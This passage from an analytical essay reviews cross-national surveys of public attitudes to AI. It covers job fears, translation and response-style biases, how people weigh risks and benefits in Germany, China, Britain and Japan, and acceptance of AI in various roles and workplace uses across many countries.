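| Age | Expected fewer jobs in 2024 | Expected fewer jobs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

In the United States, fear of job losses rose most among the youngest adults, by 12 points, while overall concern about AI hardly changed, so general concern doesn't simply follow fears about work. Pew had not asked the jobs question in any other country before, so its data can't show whether fear has risen as quickly elsewhere. АПН reports that growing general concern about AI in recent years has come from young people, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

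Most countries have no long-running series of polls on AI. Peskowitz and Law (2025) argue that governments and research institutions should pay for standardised tracking of opinion about AI. Earlier international work is a poor substitute. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, before chatbots became popular, but later polls did not repeat its questions, which limits its value as a baseline.

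### Translation and response style

It is hard to ask the same question in dozens of languages. "Excited" has no exact equivalent in Spanish, where the closest-looking word, *excitado*, can mean sexually aroused. A translator may choose *entusiasmado* instead, which is closer to "enthusiastic". In English, "concerned" can mean anything from mildly attentive to seriously worried, but in many languages the translator has to choose a weaker or stronger word. If one translation uses a strong word for concern and a weak one for excitement, people in that country will seem calmer and happier about AI than they are. Researchers often have a second translator turn the question back into the original language, which catches outright mistakes but not always differences in strength.

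People also differ in how they use the answer options. Some tend to agree with any statement, while others avoid the ends of a scale or prefer the middle. These habits, called response styles, vary between countries, so they can make poll results differ even when opinions are the same.

People's tendency to agree with any statement is a particular problem for surveys that ask about excitement and nervousness separately. Suppose that 40% of a country's people are excited, a different 40% are nervous, and another 10% agree with every statement regardless of their feelings. The survey will find that 50% are excited, 50% are nervous and 10% are both. This tendency could explain some of the mixed feelings that Ipsos found.

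A greater tendency to agree with survey statements can't easily explain the regional split, because it would lead people in Asia and Latin America to report both more excitement and more nervousness than people elsewhere. Ipsos found more excitement there, but more nervousness in Europe and North America. Pew's question largely avoids this problem because respondents can't agree with two opposite answers. However, a preference for middle answers could raise the share who say they are equally concerned and excited, even if people's feelings were no more mixed.

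### Why general questions miss automation and criticality

"AI in daily life" could mean a translation app, a chatbot that gives medical advice or software that decides who gets a loan. Pew's question doesn't specify who makes the decision or what happens if it is wrong, so respondents have to make their own assumptions. People in two countries could agree about every particular use and still answer differently if one group thinks of homework and the other thinks of surveillance. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people elsewhere. This could be because they view the same systems differently or because they have experienced different ones.

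Asking about extreme consequences doesn't make a poll question more informative if it leaves out everything else. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. Some of the 73% may have thought the risk was tiny but the outcome too terrible to ignore. Others may have been concerned because the question raised the possibility. Someone who fears extinction may still be happy for AI to read scans under a doctor's supervision.

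A question about the overall balance also doesn't measure how large people think the benefits and risks are. Suppose two people rate AI's benefits and risks from 0 to 10, and each feels more concerned than excited if risk exceeds benefit. One sees a benefit of 8 and a risk of 9, and the other a benefit of 1 and a risk of 2. Both would tell Pew they are more concerned than excited. A safer system might win over the first person, who already expects large benefits, but the second would still have little reason to use it.

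## How countries differ in weighing risks, benefits and tasks

People in one country may judge AI more harshly than people in another because they rate its risks and benefits differently, give those ratings different weight, or have a different baseline attitude. Rahman and colleagues collected the ratings needed to tell these explanations apart in Britain and the Gulf. Benefit counted for more in British judgements of the car than in Gulf ones. Researchers can make a similar comparison for two other pairs of countries, and in several larger studies people in many countries answered questions about the same list of tasks.

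### Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 52 people in Germany and 60 in China using the 71 statements from the large German survey. As in that survey, each person rated 15 of the statements on the same scales.

| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Average benefit | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Average value | −11.9 | 19.7 |
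| Weight of risk | −0.337 | −0.463 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.715 | 0.484 |
| Constant, in points | −10.3 | 10.3 |

In the study, German participants rated AI as riskier and less useful than Chinese participants did, but benefit had about twice the weight of risk in the Germans' overall judgement. In the Chinese sample, the two weights were almost equal. The study is sometimes wrongly cited as showing that Germans weigh risk above benefit. This confuses how risky people think AI is with how much that risk affects their overall judgement.

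It is less certain that the weights differ between the two countries at all. The gap in the weight of benefit is 1.8 times its standard error, and the gap in the weight of risk is about equal to its standard error. Brauner and colleagues inferred different weights partly from a pooled regression with a variable for nationality. Such a variable can only detect a difference in the constant, not in the weights, as in their comparison of experts and the public. The comparison of individuals doesn't support a difference in weights either. Their published correlations imply a standardised weight for risk of −0.23 in both countries, and for benefit of 0.65 in Germany and 0.62 in China.

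The difference in the constant is much clearer, at about five times its standard error. With the German ratings of risk and benefit, the Chinese equation predicts an average value of about 5, but the German average was −11.9. So about half of the gap in value comes from different ratings, and the rest comes from Germans valuing AI less at the same ratings. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may explain this, but they did not measure it.

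All of these results are uncertain because only about a dozen people per country rated any one statement. With so few ratings, chance can easily move an average by 15 points. The German participants rated "increases social justice" as riskier (83.3) than AI that humans can no longer control (70.4), which is hard to take seriously. The researchers recruited through their own networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey on to friends, colleagues and family. The median age was 25 in Germany and 28 in China, and most participants had a degree.

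The large German survey used the same statements, so it shows how much recruitment matters. These are the average ratings of value:

| In 10 years, AI ... | Germany, 1,100 people | Germany, 52 people | China, 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 16.0 | 45.8 | 53.3 |
| decides on medical treatments | −15.1 | 15.2 | 30.0 |
| independently drives automobiles | 3.6 | 36.1 | 46.2 |
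| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | −45.5 | −15.4 | −20.8 |
| decides who gets an important loan | −32.9 | −27.3 | 23.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −45.8 | −66.7 | −3.7 |

In the first four rows, the two German samples differ by about 30 points, while the small German sample is within 15 points of the Chinese one. For those uses, the choice of German sample mattered more than nationality. For loans and loss of control, nationality mattered more. A real national difference in acceptance is still plausible, since Brauner and colleagues note that Sindermann and colleagues found one in 2022. The Chinese participants in that study accepted AI more, but they did not clearly fear it less.

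### Britain and Japan

*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) uses much larger samples. It analyses answers from 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan, collected through online panels in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). On seven-point scales, they also rated how far they agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and that "AI scares me".

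| | Britain, simple | Britain, complex | Japan, simple | Japan, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average support | 2.72 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
| Weight of "AI is beneficial" | 0.355 | 0.230 | 0.328 | 0.225 |
| Weight of "AI scares me" | −0.162 | −0.160 | −0.038 | −0.072 |

Pickering and colleagues describe both publics as relatively open to AI in routine work, but this overstates the openness of the British, whose average is below the midpoint of 3.

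Belief in AI's benefits had almost the same weight in Britain and Japan, but fear had about four times as much weight in Britain for simple tasks and about twice as much for complex ones. Both gaps in fear's weight are at least three times their standard error, so they are firmer evidence of a national difference in weights than the German and Chinese figures. The two comparisons don't show a consistent difference between East and West, because risk had, if anything, less weight in Germany than in China. Fear of AI in general also differs from the harm a person expects from a particular use.

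In both countries, the link between believing in AI's benefits and supporting its use was about a third weaker when the task was complex. Respondents may have had routine uses in mind when they agreed that AI is beneficial. Some people may also reject AI for complex government work however useful it is. The survey gave no examples of a complex task, and complexity differs from criticality. A mistake on an unusual parking permit application can be harmless even though the task is complex, but a family can go without food if a routine benefit payment fails to arrive.

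Japanese respondents were slightly less afraid of AI and slightly more convinced of its benefits. With the British weights, those two differences predict a gap in support of 0.19 points for simple tasks and 0.15 for complex ones, but the actual gaps were 0.36 and 0.52. As with Germany and China, much of the national difference remains after accounting for what people think of AI. Some of the remainder may come from response style, since Japanese answers varied less on every attitude scale and a habit of choosing the middle option would raise a low average.

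### Four roles in 35 countries

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed a survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. A Saudi cultural centre and a polling company ran it in July and August 2023. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement about each of four roles:

| Role | What the respondent would accept | Average agreement | Range across countries |
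|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Support from AI in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8–89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Talking through a minor problem with a chatbot or similar service | 60.6% | 33.0–85.9% |
| Teacher | An AI teacher for their child | 49.8% | 24.9–77.4% |
| Doctor | A diagnosis from an AI doctor | 45.3% | 25.6–71.3% |

Yankouskaya and colleagues explain the lower figures for teachers and doctors partly by the serious consequences of an error. The order fits that explanation, since a wrong diagnosis is more likely to be fatal than a forgotten appointment. But the statements differ in other ways too. The mental health statement specified a minor problem, which excludes cases where bad advice could be fatal. The teacher and doctor statements put AI in a professional's place, while a companion that helps with daily tasks may replace nobody, so the level of automation probably rises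 along with criticality.

The order also depends on the question. Wheeler and colleagues found that Americans would give AI agents less of the work in mental health than in medicine, the reverse of the order in the 35-country survey. Their respondents decided how much of the work to give an agent that could do all of it. In the 35-country survey, the choice was between a chat about a minor problem and a diagnosis by a machine, so it isn't surprising that more people accepted the chat.

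Trust in online information was the strongest predictor for every role. The model predicts that 30.4% of people with low trust (one standard deviation below average) would accept an AI doctor, against 54.5% of people with high trust (one standard deviation above). The published description of the trust scale contradicts itself about which end means trust, but the reported direction is the plausible one. Acceptance also rose with optimism about one's own future, by 5 to 11 percentage points over the same range. Women were less willing than men in all four roles, with the largest gap for doctors (34.8% against 49.3%). Loneliness made almost no difference, even for AI companions.

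A related study of the same four roles looked at psychological needs. People who felt capable in their own lives were more open to an AI doctor or teacher, according to PsyPost's *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*. Feeling connected to others mattered little worldwide but more in some cultural contexts.

Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for trust, optimism, gender and other individual predictors, but this reduced the variance between countries by only 28%. The most and least willing countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points. This adjusted gap is probably wider for some roles. I estimate from the published spread that men's acceptance of an AI doctor would differ by about 35 points between a country one standard deviation above the average and a country one standard deviation below it.

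 The survey did not ask about risk or benefit, so it can't show whether the remaining gap comes from different expectations or different weights.

People in Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and China were among the most willing to trust AI, and people in France, Sweden and Britain were among the least. In Britain, 25% would accept an AI doctor, 25% an AI teacher, 41% AI for mental health and over half an AI companion, according to mHealthSpot's *Millions willing to trust AI with therapy, teaching their children*. The survey was online, so it may overstate enthusiasm in poorer countries, and the gap between Egypt and France may be smaller across their whole populations.

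### Six occupations in 20 countries

Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries how afraid they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist (*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, published online in 2024). Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53.

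Indians and Saudis were among the most willing to hand roles to AI in one study and among the most afraid of it in the other. They may feel both more hope and more fear than people elsewhere. They may also be more likely to agree with statements and choose high numbers, which would raise both results. Either way, a country's place in a ranking depends on whether researchers ask what people would accept or what they fear.

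People across the 20 countries largely agreed about which occupations they feared AI taking on. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that people fear AI journalists less because they can decide for themselves what to do with the news, whereas a court's decision leaves them little choice. The survey did not test whether this control over the outcome explains the difference.

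Dong and colleagues tested another explanation, that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the qualities the job needs. Respondents rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be, and how much of each quality AI could have at its full potential. The researchers then counted the qualities, from 0 to 8, on which AI's potential reached the requirement. For example, if someone rates the intelligence a judge needs at 85 and AI's potential at 95, intelligence counts as a match, but fairness does not if they rate the requirement at 90 and AI's potential at 80.

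Fear was about one point lower for each extra match. The score explained only 0.4% of the variance in fear among individuals, but 40% across the averages for each occupation in each country. As in the German survey, much of the better fit comes from averaging. Part of the 40% also reflects differences between occupations that people in most countries recognise, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers controlled for each occupation's general level of fear.

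The qualities people thought a job required alone explained 28.5% of the variance in countries' average fear of AI, while AI's perceived potential to show those qualities explained practically none. A campaign to convince people that AI is warm or fair might therefore do little to reduce fear.

The mismatch score also underestimated fear of AI judges in most countries. Similarly, people in Switzerland gave AI a smaller share of court judgments than Michel and Siegrist's equation predicted from AI's objectivity and risk. Because two different models fail to fully explain attitudes to AI judges, a moral objection is more plausible than it was from the Swiss data alone. China, Japan and Turkey did not show the expected link between mismatch and fear, but a few exceptions among 20 countries could be chance.

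### AI at work in the European Union

The European data cover more closely related tasks. In April and May 2024, interviewers for Special Eurobarometer 554, an EU opinion survey, questioned 26,415 people in all 27 member states about eight uses of AI at work. Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2026), in *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, analysed the answers:

| Use of AI | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
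| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% |
| Allocating tasks or managing shifts | 49% | 44% |
| Handling workers' personal data | 44% | 49% |
| Gathering extra information on job applicants | 43% | 50% |
| Selecting applicants | 36% | 57% |
| Assessing workers' performance | 36% | 57% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% |
| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% |

Moving from gathering information to selecting applicants is close to a change in automation within one task, and it lowered approval by 7 points. Approval of automatic firing was another 20 points lower. Being fired is usually worse than not getting a job, but this was also the only item with the word "automatically", which rules out a human check. Monitoring was less popular than selecting applicants, even though it decides nothing by itself. Privacy or resentment of the employer is a more likely reason for that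 than automation or criticality.

Roszkowska and Wachowicz also scored each country's attitude to each use of AI on an index from 0 (everyone answered "very negative") to 1 (everyone answered "very positive"). For automatic firing, the index ranged from 0.060 in Sweden to 0.385 in Poland. Swedes strongly supported using AI for safety, so they were not hostile to AI in general. Among the 27 countries, those with more support for using AI for safety tended to have less support for using it for firing (a correlation of −0.73).

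Countries differ both in how much people like AI overall and in how much their opinion depends on what it is used for. In Sweden, the index for safety was at least 0.54 higher than the index for firing. In Poland, no use scored above 0.604, so the gap was at most 0.22. Swedes hold some of the strongest opinions in Europe on individual uses, but an average over all eight places Sweden in the middle of the ranking.

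### Tasks compared with countries

Whether the task or the country matters more depends on which tasks and countries researchers include. In the 35-country study, the two kinds of difference are about the same size when measured by standard deviation, which is 13.5 points across the four role averages and 12.0 to 16.2 points across countries, depending on the role. Ranges make countries look more important, since the average for companions was 30 points above the average for doctors, while countries differed by 38 to 53 points on a single role. Standard deviations are fairer because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared, and the study had 35 countries and only four roles.

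In Britain and Japan, the effect of task complexity and the difference between countries are also similar in size. Moving from simple to complex tasks lowered support by 0.49 points in Britain and 0.33 in Japan, while support in the two countries differed by 0.36 points on simple tasks and 0.52 on complex ones.

In the European data, the use of AI mattered more than the country. The average index was 0.365 higher for safety than for firing, even though the data covered only eight uses. The gap across the 27 countries was 0.325 for firing, where they differed most, and 0.261 for monitoring. This may be partly because EU countries are more alike than Egypt and France are, and because the uses ranged from protecting workers to dismissing them.

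Both kinds of difference are small compared with the disagreement within a country. In Dong and colleagues' study, the country averages for fear of AI in a given occupation had a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 points, well beyond what chance would produce. But the published variances imply a standard deviation of roughly 30 points among individuals' answers, so knowing someone's nationality would barely help predict their fear of an AI doctor.

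### Culture as an explanation

Researchers often attribute national differences to culture, especially to the dimensions on which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries. One is individualism, how far people see themselves as independent rather than as members of a group. Another is uncertainty avoidance, how uncomfortable they are with ambiguous situations. Researchers can easily construct a plausible explanation from either. Individualists may see AI as a threat to their privacy, and people who dislike uncertainty may avoid a machine they can't understand, or welcome one that follows rules.

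Most of the studies that attribute differences between countries to culture did not measure it. Brauner and colleagues suggest that individualism may make Germans more critical of AI and collectivism may make Chinese people more favourable, but they recorded only where participants came from, which they acknowledge is a crude substitute for measuring culture. They also measured trust in other people, willingness to take risks and readiness to use technology. Only readiness to use technology differed clearly between the samples, and it was higher among the Germans, which should have made them more positive about AI.

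Yankouskaya and colleagues propose that countries with strict social norms accept AI more readily because they are used to formal rules. They did not measure strictness in their model and relied on earlier research on countries such as Egypt and India. They also mention shortages of doctors and teachers, the stigma of mental illness and optimistic government messages about AI. Any of these could explain the difference between Egypt and France, and the survey can't show which ones do. Roszkowska and Wachowicz similarly attribute the Nordic pattern to high trust in institutions without testing that explanation.

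Dong and colleagues correlated each country's fear with its published scores for individualism and four other Hofstede dimensions, and with its wealth, religiosity, rule of law and strictness of social norms. None of the correlations was significant for any occupation. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate effect of culture. They don't list uncertainty avoidance among the dimensions, so their study doesn't test whether it drives fear of AI. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of 20 countries by S. Wang that included Hofstede's dimensions and found that age, gender and education explained more than those dimensions did.

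Even a strong correlation across countries would not show that individualism makes people wary of AI. Individualistic countries also tend to be rich, and the individualists within them might be the most enthusiastic users of AI. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure each respondent's values and see whether accounting for those values shrinks the gap between countries.

*Humans vs. AI* (Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries in July 2019. People with more trust in political institutions were more positive about AI that recommends news or moderates social media. People with more trust in the media were more negative about AI that writes or recommends news. People may accept AI more when they trust whoever oversees it, and less when they trust the people it would replace. Knowing that a country is "high-trust" therefore doesn't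 help much in predicting its view of AI.

In Britain and Japan, trust in government was associated with more support for AI, and the Japanese trusted their government more, by half a point on a seven-point scale. Even with the largest weight that Pickering and colleagues report for trust in government, that difference accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.36-point gap between the two countries on simple tasks.
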